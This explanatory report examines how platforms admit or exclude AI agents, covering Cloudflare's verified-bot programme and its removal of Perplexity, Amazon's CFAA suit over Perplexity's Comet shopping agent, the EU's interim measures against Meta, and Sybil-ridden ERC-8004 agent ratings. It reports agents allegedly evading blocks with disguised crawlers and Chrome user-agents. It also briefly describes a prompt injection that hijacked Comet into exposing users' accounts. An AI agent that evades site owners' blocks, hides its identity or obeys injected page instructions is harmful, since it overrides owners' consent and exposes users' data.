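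It also mentions no warning before a removal. One ground for removal is that an attacker has taken over the operator's addresses. Acting without warning makes sense in that case, as it did when browser makers dropped the certificate authority DigiNotar. Another ground is that a bot's traffic doesn't match its stated purpose. Deciding that takes judgement, and the operator might have a good explanation. A shopping agent that suddenly reads thousands of news pages could be scraping them, or it could be helping its users plan holidays.

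Small operators have also faced a traffic minimum. An older version of the policy, Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy*, required more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains. A new agent could struggle to reach that number while sites blocked it as unverified. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* adds that Cloudflare removed entries when their traffic lapsed and restored them when it resumed. The current policy no longer lists a traffic minimum.

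### Judging conduct after admission

Cloudflare wants to keep judging bots after admitting them to its list. It distinguishes risk, the chance that a particular request is harmful, from trust, which a bot builds up over time. In October 2026 it described a "trust band" for verified bots. Rijo reports that the band will reflect whether a bot obeys robots.txt and slows down when a site replies that it is sending too many requests. Cloudflare plans to publish the bands and later let customers choose how low a bot's band may fall before they treat the bot differently, but it has set no date.

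The trust band is promising for due process. It measures conduct that sites object to, and Cloudflare says it will show which behaviours each band was based on. An operator could compare those with its own logs. A graded rating also lets Cloudflare respond to a minor fault without removing the bot from the list.

Precursor, Cloudflare's session monitor, is harder to contest because it mainly measures how human a visitor seems. Cloudflare reported that it made 206 million evaluations across 73,438 domains in one 24-hour period, but gave no false positive rate. If one evaluation in 10,000 led to a wrong block, there would be about 20,600 wrong blocks a day.

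Cloudflare also found that control often passes from a person to an agent and back within a single visit, for example when a shopper browses and then has an agent check out. It warned that site owners need to understand the intent in such cases to avoid blocking customers they want, and a score for how human the visitor seems can't show that intent.

The company's next detector, Adaptive Intelligence, will adjust itself continuously instead of waiting for a new version. This should help it keep up with attackers, who can change their methods within hours. It may also make complaints harder to resolve, because the model that blocked an agent may have changed by the time someone investigates. Cloudflare could address this by storing the score and the main signals behind each block.

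People who weren't using agents have had similar trouble. In March 2025 The Register reported that Cloudflare's checks were blocking users of three little-used browsers, Pale Moon, Falkon and SeaMonkey, from some websites. The evidence was users' complaints, and nobody counted how many people were affected. An average error rate can hide such a fault, just as it can hide one small operator's losses. If a detector blocks every user of a browser that accounts for one visitor in 5,000, its false positive rate rises by only 0.02 percentage points.

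### Random refusals and fake prices

In August 2026 Cloudflare announced new ways for sites to respond to bots, planned for towards the end of the year. It argued that if a site always sends the same refusal, a malicious developer can study the refusals and work out how the defences operate. The announced responses include:

- choosing at random whether to block a suspected bot, challenge it or let it through;
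- leading an unauthorised bot into an endless maze of AI-generated pages;
- giving it useless summaries, or deliberately fake content such as false prices or stock levels;
- making legitimate bots queue instead of refusing them.

Queuing is fair enough, since the agent gets in eventually. The others work by keeping the bot's operator from knowing what has happened, so they deny the operator notice.

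Suppose a site wrongly suspects a traveller's agent, which needs five requests to make a booking. For each request, the site picks one of the three responses at random, with equal probability, and the agent can't pass a challenge. The agent then has a one in three chance of getting through each request, and a one in 243 chance of completing the booking. It would fail at different steps on different attempts, so the operator might spend days looking for a bug in its own software.

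Fake content could do more harm, because neither the agent nor the traveller would know anything was wrong. An agent comparing fares might report a false price and lead the traveller to buy a worse ticket elsewhere. Cloudflare intends these measures for malicious or unauthorised bots, but whether they affect only those bots depends on how accurately the site's classifier sorts visitors. Cloudflare separates "definitely automated" traffic from "likely automated" traffic, and even the first label doesn't mean that the traffic is harmful.

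Cloudflare could inform honest operators without helping attackers by notifying the operators through a separate channel. Laxman describes plans for a tool that would show operators how websites treat their bots. If the tool included refusals, a verified operator could learn about a mistake from its dashboard while the response to the bot itself stayed uninformative, but an operator outside the directory would still get no notice.

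### What happened to the September defaults

Many site owners never change their initial settings, so Cloudflare's defaults can decide more cases than its detectors do. On 1 July 2026, Cloudflare announced that from 15 September it would by default block agents on new sites' pages that carry ads. It would also block Training bots, which collect material for AI models, but not Search bots. Lee and Becker reasoned that an ad is a sign that the owner wants a human to see the page. Cloudflare (2026) repeated the plan in its changelog.

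Seven weeks later, Lee's *Say it once* described different defaults. New customers who say they earn money from ads would start with Training disallowed, and other new customers would start with no blocks. Lee didn't mention a default block on agents for ad-funded sites. But PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026), published a week after Lee's post, still reported that the July default for agents would take effect. An operator following the announcements could not have been sure whether new ad-funded sites would admit its agent.

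The rules also changed for some of the largest crawlers. Under the July plan, a crawler used for both search and training would be blocked wherever the site's owner had blocked training. Lee and Becker gave Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's crawlers as examples. In August Cloudflare offered to let such crawlers keep their access if their operators respected a site's refusal of training, let the site opt out of AI summaries, reported which pages were available for training, and showed publicly that refusing didn't hurt the site's search results. On 15 September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an "Accountable" designation and a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft.

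The conditions may well be good for publishers, and Cloudflare had a strong reason to compromise, since few sites could accept disappearing from Google. But three of the world's largest companies ended up with a shared model, while a startup applies through a submission form. Laxman says one of Cloudflare's longer-term goals is to give operators a way to ask websites for access.

### The removal of Perplexity

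Cloudflare's best-known removal came on 4 August 2025, when it took Perplexity, an AI search company, off its list of verified bots. Cloudflare explained its reasons in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025). Customers had complained that Perplexity was still reading their pages after they had disallowed its bots in robots.txt and blocked them with firewall rules.

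To test this, Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, told all bots to stay out and blocked Perplexity's declared bots. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and received detailed answers about their content. Cloudflare said that when sites blocked the declared bots, Perplexity used a second crawler that presented itself as a Chrome browser. Cloudflare reported 3 to 6 million requests a day from this crawler, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared bot.

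Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, whose bot read robots.txt and stopped. When Cloudflare lifted that restriction but showed a block page, the bot stopped again.

Perplexity replied in a blog post, *Agents or Bots?*, that Cloudflare had blamed it for someone else's traffic. It said the 3 to 6 million requests came from Browserbase, a company that rents automated browsers to many customers, and that Perplexity's own use of Browserbase came to fewer than 45,000 requests a day. If so, Perplexity was responsible for at most 1.5% of the traffic Cloudflare attributed to it. Perplexity also argued that an assistant is not a crawler when it fetches a page because a user asked about it, so rules written for crawlers shouldn't apply.

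The reply about Browserbase casts doubt on the scale of the alleged evasion, but it doesn't explain the test results. Perplexity described pages on unindexed sites that had blocked its bots, so some software must have fetched them for it. The argument about users is a reasonable objection to applying robots.txt, but it is much weaker against a firewall block, because a site owner who blocks Perplexity's user-directed bot by name clearly doesn't want it there.

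Cloudflare investigated the complaints, applied its own policy and published its evidence when it announced the removal, with no neutral party deciding the dispute. Its post explains the decision in far more detail than most gatekeepers do, but doesn't mention asking Perplexity for an explanation first. The post also gives daily totals without the underlying logs, so outsiders couldn't check whose traffic Cloudflare had counted, whereas anyone can inspect the certificate in a dispute about certificates.

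A signature from Browserbase would have helped by showing that the requests weren't sent from Perplexity's own servers, but not which Browserbase customer had ordered them, which was the fact in dispute. Later that month, Browserbase was in the first group of agents that Cloudflare recognised by signature, according to Lee's *The age of agents*.

The comparison with ChatGPT is also less convincing now. In December 2025 OpenAI removed the commitment to robots.txt from its description of the bot that Cloudflare had praised, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026). OpenAI argued, much as Perplexity had, that fetching a page for a user is not automated crawling. Cloudflare's policy requires verified bots to obey robots.txt, so Perplexity could fairly ask whether Cloudflare has repeated the test on ChatGPT since then, although the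 new wording doesn't prove that the bot behaves differently.

Cloudflare still cited the removal as a precedent in October 2026. The July 2026 version of Cloudflare's policy, *Verified bots* (2026), names Perplexity's user-directed bot as an example of an AI assistant. But the example appears in a list of old categories, so it doesn't show that Cloudflare has restored the bot's status. A separate dispute between Perplexity and Amazon did reach a court.

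### Who checks Cloudflare?

Hogg and Hwang (2025), in *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*, object that one company maintains the list of AI bots to block and changes it unilaterally. They say Cloudflare protects more than 82% of the sites that use software to defend against bots and traffic floods. Its share of all websites is about 20%. They accept that abusive scraping is a problem for small publishers, but want open standards to govern access. They also ask whether a new crawler that competed with one of Cloudflare's partners might "conveniently end up on the block list".

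They give no example of this happening, but Cloudflare's commercial interests have grown since they wrote. In August, Cloudflare (2026) announced wallets that will give AI agents a way to pay and a verifiable identity. PPC Land reports that in July Cloudflare began a pilot giving OpenAI access to signals from its network. Cloudflare also sells a remote browser for agents that competes with Browserbase's. It has admitted Browserbase and another competitor, Anchor Browser, to its list alongside its own product, which is some evidence of fair treatment. The refusal of a competitor would be stronger evidence either way, but the public directory doesn't show refusals.

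Cloudflare's main answer is that each site owner decides whom to admit. Owners can allow or block Search, Agent and Training bots on any plan, including the free one. In November, Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) introduced further controls over personal agents. This answer is convincing for owners who have made a choice, but less so for those who have kept the defaults or who rely on the word "Verified" without knowing how Cloudflare awards it. Lee and Becker themselves call the loss of trusted status across Cloudflare's network "a deterrent with teeth", but it could hardly be a strong deterrent if most owners decided for themselves.

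Cloudflare also points to its openness. It publishes a list of every bot it tracks, with some details about each. In October 2025 it released an open format for registries of agents, which are plain text lists of the places where agents publish their keys. A site can import lists from several publishers, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*. A site could technically do without Cloudflare's list, but somebody else would have to maintain a good one and site owners would have to take the trouble to use it. Agent Community similarly praises the signature standard but describes the programme built on it as centralised and good for Cloudflare's business.

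In November 2026 Cloudflare announced a coalition called Trusted Agent Delegation, which will take its proposals to standards bodies including the Internet Engineering Task Force. Rijo notes that the coalition's members are unnamed. Its premise is that Cloudflare and its customers now see an intermediary where they used to see a user. It wants sites to be able to recognise users who come through an agent, serve them and hold them accountable as if they had visited directly.

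Acting against one user of an agent service spares the others, but it could mean that people have to identify themselves to read pages they can now read anonymously. To avoid this, Cloudflare has proposed anonymous credentials, which would let a site limit or block one abusive user without learning who any of the users are.

Operators would benefit if the coalition also standardised refusals. Agent Community proposes a common set of failure codes that any company checking signatures could send and any agent could read. An operator that received a code meaning "expired signature" or "owner blocks all agents" would know whether to fix its software, contact the site or give up. Neither code would reveal how a detector recognises abuse.

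### Card networks and other detectors

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay are programmes for shopping agents built on Web Bot Auth. An agent registers with the card network and signs its requests, and a company such as Cloudflare checks the signatures for the shop, according to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*. In a Cloudflare press release (2025), Visa's Jack Forestell said merchants shouldn't have to choose between blocking bots and serving real customers.

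Registration gives a shop a better reason to trust an agent than a signature alone, because it shows that a payment network has accepted the agent. It also gives the card networks a new power to exclude agents. Mastercard already runs MATCH, a list of terminated merchants with no outside appeal. An operator would do well to find out how Mastercard removes agents, and whether anyone reviews those decisions, before building its business on Agent Pay.

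Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel also check signatures, according to *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on the protocol. Fingerprint, another detection company, recognises authorised agents from hundreds of browser, device and network signals, according to *Showing up on the web with agent identity*, a page by its partner Browserbase. An agent can use the same key everywhere, but each company decides what to do with a valid signature. An operator that Cloudflare has removed may therefore still reach sites protected by its rivals. It could point to its record on those sites when it asks Cloudflare to reconsider.

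## Platforms that shut out agents, in court and before competition authorities

In August 2025, Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots, and nobody outside Cloudflare reviewed the decision. Three months later, after Amazon's own blocks had failed to keep Perplexity's shopping agent out of its store, Amazon went to court for an order to do so. In Europe, competition authorities have ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp. In the Amazon and Meta disputes, judges or regulators with no commercial stake in the outcome weighed the platform's reasons, but few operators could get a hearing this way.

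### Why Amazon sued

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in the store. Perplexity launched the Assistant anyway. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* reports that Perplexity released an update to evade Amazon's blocking and Amazon then sent a cease-and-desist letter. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025.

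*Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post by a former Mozilla employee on the blog Educated Guesswork, quotes and criticises the three main objections in Amazon's complaint.

One was about identification. Amazon requires agents to identify themselves, but Comet sent the same user-agent name as Google's Chrome, so the Assistant looked like a person shopping in Chrome. The post replies that browsers have long borrowed each other's names because many sites disable features for browsers they don't recognise. This explains why a new browser would copy Chrome's name, but not why Perplexity refused to mark the agent's activity after Amazon asked. Perplexity had a practical reason to refuse, since Amazon said the label would let it block the Assistant. Operators have little incentive to identify their agents honestly if doing so only gets the agents blocked.

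Amazon also warned that criminals could hijack the agent to steal customers' data. The usual method is prompt injection, which hides instructions in a web page or image so that the AI model follows them as if they came from the user. The browser company Brave demonstrated such an attack on Comet, in which a user's request to summarize a Reddit page gave the attacker access to the user's Perplexity account and Gmail messages. The risk is real, but Educated Guesswork points out that ordinary browser flaws can do as much damage, and doubts that security alone explains the lawsuit.

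Amazon's remaining objection was that the agent spoiled the shopping experience Amazon had designed for each customer. That experience includes advertising. Sellers pay Amazon to show their products higher on the page, and an agent can ignore those placements.

Perplexity accused Amazon of using "legal threats and intimidation to block innovation", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

### An injunction that never took effect

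Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California statute. Breaking the CFAA can be a crime, and victims can also sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity:

- intentionally accessed a computer;
- had no authorisation, or exceeded what it had;
- obtained information from a protected computer, which in practice can be almost any computer connected to the internet;
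- caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order meant to hold while the case continues. She followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a service collecting data for Facebook's users needed permission from both the users and Facebook. Amazon's customers had given the Assistant access to their accounts, but Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out.

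*Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) calls this a "platform-veto rule" because a platform could expose an AI company to federal liability simply by objecting to its agent. The only harm the platform would have to show is the $5,000 loss, which can include the cost of responding to the agent.

The Ninth Circuit paused the injunction before it could take effect on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

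### Why the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw the injunction out. The decision depended on the word "access", and therefore on how the Assistant works. The law firm WSGR summarises the court's description:

1. The user tells the Assistant what to find.
2. The browser, running on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
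4. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the page, and the Assistant carries them out in the browser.

On this account, only the user's browser communicates with Amazon's servers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had interpreted "access" as entering a computer system or a part of one. Judge Milan Smith wrote for the three-judge panel that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers just by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The Assistant could not count as the one entering them either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" does so and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), so the user was the one who accessed them. The California claim failed for the same reason.

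The panel did not overrule *Power Ventures*. It noted that the earlier court had assumed the company accessed Facebook and focused on whether it had permission. The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Amazon were right, customers who used the Assistant might be guilty of helping Perplexity gain unauthorised access.

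Bristows' *Agentic AI* finds the court's reasoning difficult because it attributed everything the Assistant did to the user, even though the Assistant can't navigate Amazon without Perplexity's instructions. A user who asks for the cheapest kettle doesn't decide which links the Assistant clicks. The lenity argument is more convincing, since it holds even if Perplexity directs much of what the Assistant does.

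The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. It considered a worse shopping experience an abstract harm, and thought users would blame the Assistant because they had chosen to use it. It called the cybersecurity evidence limited.

Perplexity got a neutral assessment of whether its agent was harming Amazon, which most blocked operators never get. This happened only because Amazon needed a court's help to block the agent, whereas a platform that can block agents on its own doesn't have to produce any evidence.

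### What has happened since

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (Yona 2026). It argued that the ruling had "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" for agents (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then amended its complaint. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement is about how the Assistant reaches Amazon, and Amazon can prove it false, the ruling could lose its factual basis. Constantin also reports that Amazon has blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its store.

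### What the ruling leaves open

The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to prove access on the evidence so far. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the panel didn't decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation or whether Amazon had shown enough loss.

**Terms of service.** According to a footnote in the opinion, Amazon can still regulate access through its user terms. Contract claims can be serious. The data company hiQ won a well-known CFAA ruling after scraping public LinkedIn profiles, but a court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). United's ban on agents also relies partly on contract.

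These terms may affect users more than operators, because users are the ones who agreed to them. Amazon can close the accounts of customers who break its rules by sending agents, although Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that it had closed any over the Assistant. A user whose account was closed for this reason probably couldn't appeal under the EU's Digital Services Act.

**Technical blocking.** Amazon can keep trying to detect and block the Assistant. The ruling doesn't settle whether a developer may evade such a block. According to WSGR, the court did not consider the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's rules against circumventing technical protections, among other laws.

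Many agents run on the AI company's computers instead of the user's. Wu gives the example of ChatGPT's agent, which OpenAI said used "its own virtual computer". The company's machine then contacts the website directly. The court did not decide whether that would count as access by the company, or whether a company with more control over its agent might be the one gaining access.

Two agents could therefore buy the same kettle for the same user and face different legal risks because of where their software runs. Wu proposes asking whom the agent was acting for. A company whose agent follows the user's instructions would share the user's right to access the site, but would lose that right by using the session for its own purposes, such as collecting data for another product. This test fits the interests at stake better than the location of a server does. Its weakness is that the website can't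 see what the user asked for. Wu replies that the site can examine the requests it receives and obtain the rest in litigation, but litigation would be slow and expensive.

The Ninth Circuit's interpretation binds federal trial courts in the western states the circuit covers, including California and Washington. Appeals courts elsewhere could interpret "access" differently.

Amazon's loss of its injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent makes it harder to use anti-hacking law against one kind of agent, but doesn't give any agent a right to enter, or its operator a right to reasons or an appeal. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, overstates the change in saying that retailers and publishers "now face agent traffic no statute lets them bar", because a site doesn't need a statute to turn a visitor away.

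### Meta's ban on rival assistants

Meta's WhatsApp has an interface that businesses use to connect their systems to the messaging service. AI companies used it to offer general-purpose assistants that people could message like any other contact. These included ChatGPT, Perplexity, and smaller services such as Luzia and Poke, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition* (2026).

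On 15 October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban such assistants from the interface starting on 15 January 2026. An airline could still use AI to answer its customers' questions, but a company whose main product was the assistant would lose access. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained available.

Meta argued that the chatbots strained a system it had built for businesses to talk to their customers. It also said that people could reach rival assistants through app stores, websites and other channels, so WhatsApp was not an essential route to the market. The argument about strain might justify limits on traffic or a charge that covers costs, but it is a weaker reason for excluding every rival, including those with few users.

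Italy's competition authority acted first, ordering Meta in December 2025 to suspend the ban there while it investigated. The European Commission opened its own investigation the same month. In February 2026 it sent Meta formal objections, set out in its *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026).

On 4 March Meta readmitted the assistants for a fee. The Commission concluded that the fee had the same practical effect as the ban and sent further objections in April. PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026) reports that the Commission then extended its case to Italy and held an oral hearing in May.

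On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before the ban. The Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) says that Meta must keep to those terms until a final decision, which has no legal deadline. Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys the order.

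The Commission gave Meta written reasons, time to reply and a hearing before restricting what the company could do, while Meta gave the assistants' makers three months' notice before shutting them out.

### What competition law asks

EU law doesn't forbid a company from refusing to deal with others. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids the abuse of a dominant position, so the Commission had to establish several things, at least "at first sight":

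- **Dominance.** It found that WhatsApp had been dominant among consumer communication apps in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023.
- **Foreclosure**, which means shutting competitors out of a market. The ban left Meta AI as the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp.
- **Urgency.** An interim order requires a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The Commission reasoned that the market for assistants was at a key moment, when small firms could still challenge large ones.

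The Commission also stressed that Meta had developed the interface for other companies and had previously let the assistants use it. This matters because EU courts are more reluctant to make a dominant firm share something it built only for itself, and normally require the excluded company to show that it can't do without access. Meta's argument about app stores would be stronger under that stricter test.

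Most refusals of AI agents would fail at least one of these requirements. An airline's website is unlikely to dominate any market for reaching travellers, and an airline that doesn't offer a general-purpose agent doesn't compete with the agents it blocks. Amazon is closer to Meta's position because it has its own agent, "Buy for Me", which Wu says completes purchases on other retailers' sites. But a competitor would still have to prove that Amazon was dominant in a relevant market. It would also struggle to argue that Amazon had opened its store to agents and then closed it, since Amazon objected to Perplexity's agent from the start.

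A mistake about one small operator is even harder to challenge under competition law, because the law protects the market and an operator's own loss is not enough. Suppose ten assistants use a dominant platform, and the platform's classifier wrongly blocks one that has 1% of their users. Its operator loses all its business there, but nine assistants with 99% of the users remain, so competition has hardly suffered.

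Small firms benefit most from competition enforcement when a platform has excluded larger firms too. The Commission's order covers Luzia and Poke on the same terms as ChatGPT, and neither had to win a separate case. But they waited almost five months from the start of the ban, and an assistant that depended on WhatsApp for most of its users might not have survived that long. Five months is fast for the Commission, which had issued only one earlier interim order under the same regulation, against the chipmaker Broadcom.

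American law offers less protection against exclusion, because the Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that even a monopolist usually has no duty to help its rivals. The exceptions are narrow and mostly involve a monopolist ending an existing, profitable arrangement.

An operator in the EU can complain to a national authority as well as to the Commission. Italy's authority restrained Meta before the ban took effect, so a national complaint may sometimes be quicker. But authorities choose which cases to pursue, and they are more likely to take up a ban that affects a whole market than one startup's dispute with a bot detector.

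## A public rating registry for agents on the blockchain

Few operators will ever get a judge or a competition authority to review a refusal. Some developers want to make operators less dependent on gatekeepers by keeping agents' ratings in a public record that no company controls. Their most prominent attempt is ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain. According to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from a company that sells blockchain services, authors from Google, Coinbase, the Ethereum Foundation and the wallet maker MetaMask proposed it in August 2025. The first registries opened in January 2026 and now run on more than twenty networks.

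### Three registries and no judge

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers copy and keep synchronized. Anyone can add an entry by paying a small fee, but no single company can edit or delete old entries. People act through addresses, which resemble account numbers, and can create as many as they like without giving a name. Programs stored on the blockchain, called smart contracts, automatically apply the rules written into them.

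ERC-8004 describes three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file that describes the agent and how to reach it. The owner can sell the number, and Singh warns that the buyer gets the agent's ratings along with it.
- The reputation registry holds feedback. Each record contains the agent's number, the reviewer's address, a numerical rating and up to two tags for what the rating measures, such as "uptime". It can also link to a longer review, which may include proof of payment.
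- The validation registry is for independent checks, such as rerunning a task to see if the agent did it properly. Singh reports that the developers withdrew it for rework, so the official version currently lacks it.

The reputation registry's rules are simple, as Xiong, Li and colleagues explain in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026):

| Action | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Rate an agent | Any address except the agent's owner and the addresses that manage it for the owner |
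| Withdraw a rating | Only the reviewer, and the record stays visible |
| Reply to a rating | Anyone |
| Delete a rating, or rule on whether it is true | Nobody |

An operator can therefore see every rating and post a reply beside it, but can't get a false rating withdrawn unless the reviewer agrees. Unlike a credit bureau, the registry never removes old or unverifiable entries.

An earlier draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* accepted ratings only from clients the agent had authorised, normally when it took on their task. This would have kept out strangers, but an operator could still have authorised fake clients, and Sybil attacks remained possible, as noted in the draft. A commenter in the standard's discussion thread argued that the requirement would only discourage feedback. The deployed version dropped the requirement, making it easier for unhappy clients to complain, but also for people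 who have never used the agent to pose as clients.

The registry has no official score. In the first draft of *ERC-8004*, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) expected outside services to calculate scores from the raw feedback. Quicknode (2026), which runs one such service, counts only ratings between 0 and 100 whose tags suggest they are quality scores. Another service could make different choices and give the same agent a different score. An operator who disputes an agent's score would have to complain to the scoring service, which is again a private gatekeeper.

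### What 155,000 ratings were worth

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three busiest networks (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) from launch until 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file listing a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
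| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents that keep any rating once flagged ones are removed | 1,312 (84%) | 954 (22%) | 3,770 (13%) |
| Median cost of making or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The paper calls the services in the second row live, but the researchers counted services declared in the files, so the share that work may be lower. An empty registration isn't necessarily a sign of fraud. Some people reserve an identity before their agent is ready, and one platform, Nookplot, registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to other addresses. Still, the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are in use.

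Hardly any ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. On each network, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of payment that agents commonly accept, though some of the other reviewers may have used a free service.

Agents' scores also varied by network. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. Nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, but their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100, and the correlation between the two scores was only 0.05. A gatekeeper that required a score of at least 80 could have admitted or refused many of these agents depending on which network it checked.

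### Ruining a score for less than a cent

The reputation registry's contract can return an average of an agent's ratings, and it accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One new rating of about −155,000 would lower that average to zero.

A careful scoring service would ignore such a number, but an attacker could still raise the average with ordinary ratings. If an agent has four ratings averaging 80, four more ratings of 100 would raise the average to 90. Most agents have so few ratings that an attacker would need even fewer. The median agent needed only one extra rating of 100 to reach 90, so the costs in the table are the network's fee for posting one rating.

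Honest reviewers can distort the average too, because the standard sets no common scale. On Ethereum, some ratings tagged "review" were out of 5 and others out of 100, so a perfect 5 could look like 5 out of 100. On Base, 730 records gave an agent's revenue.

Under the standard, users are supposed to choose which reviewers to count, and the raw average was never presented as a safe guide. Xiong and colleagues reply that the services needed to judge reviewers don't exist yet.

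Little money is at stake so far. Among agents on Base with payments the researchers could trace, the median had received $0.70. That is still 259 times the cost of the attack, which would be the same for an agent that handled a million dollars. The researchers didn't measure whether any operator had lost business. But an extortionist could use false ratings this cheap, as extortionists use fake reviews of businesses, and no company could take the ratings down.

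### How the researchers identified Sybils

Xiong and colleagues inferred the Sybil figures from payments. A new address can't pay fees until someone sends it cryptocurrency. The researchers traced back the payments that first funded each reviewer's address and flagged reviewers whose trails led to the same source.

Reviewer accounts funded from the same source don't necessarily have the same owner. Many people buy cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one address. The researchers excluded smart contracts as sources, but they don't mention excluding exchanges' wallets. An app's real users would also look suspicious if the app gave them a little money for fees. A similar mistake occurs when email blocklists include shared IP addresses.

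The method can also miss fakes if someone funds each address from a different exchange account or through a smart contract. The researchers traced 80 reviewers on Base to a single funder who had used a contract, so the test did not cover them. Each of the 80 gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 never made another transaction.

The behaviour of the largest flagged groups makes coincidence unlikely. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common source wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all the ratings on that network. About 73% of their ratings were exactly 70. Independent customers don't behave like this. An automated testing service might, and 70 is an odd score to give an agent you want to promote.

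Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The study therefore gives strong evidence that much of the feedback was automated and coordinated, but weaker evidence that it was dishonest.

Outsiders could do this study only because the records are public. They couldn't study Cloudflare's planned trust bands this way unless Cloudflare published the data behind them.

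Later counts suggest that genuine reputations remain rare. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David counted each agent's reviewers on Ethereum up to 9 June 2026. About 95% of agents had none. Of the 1,652 that had any, only 35 had more than four, and 1,473 had exactly one, so their scores reflect a single reviewer's opinion.

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 ratings across 26 networks, with the ratings concentrated on Base. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of identities at more than 550,000 by October. The registry is growing, but these totals don't show how many independent people are reviewing agents.

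### Why cheap identities are hard on newcomers

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed the underlying problem in 2001. If people can change their names for free, a cheat with a bad reputation can start again under a new one. A market can discourage this by treating all newcomers badly, including honest ones, until they have built up a good record, so that an established name is worth keeping. They proved that no arrangement does much better when changing names is free. An entry fee would let the market trust newcomers sooner, but it would shut out those who couldn't afford it.

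*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed addition to ERC-8004, imposes dues of this kind. It halves the score of an agent with one rating and gives full weight only to agents with at least 1,024 ratings, so a new agent would score badly even if it had done nothing wrong. But a dishonest operator could post 1,024 fake ratings on Base for about $2.76, which is too little for the dues to deter cheating.

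*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) applies the theory to agent markets. In its model, a better and longer record brings an agent more business. In each period the agent can work honestly for a fee, or steal some of the money customers entrusted to it and start again with a poor reputation or none. Stealing pays if the immediate gain exceeds the cost of starting again plus the future income the agent gives up.

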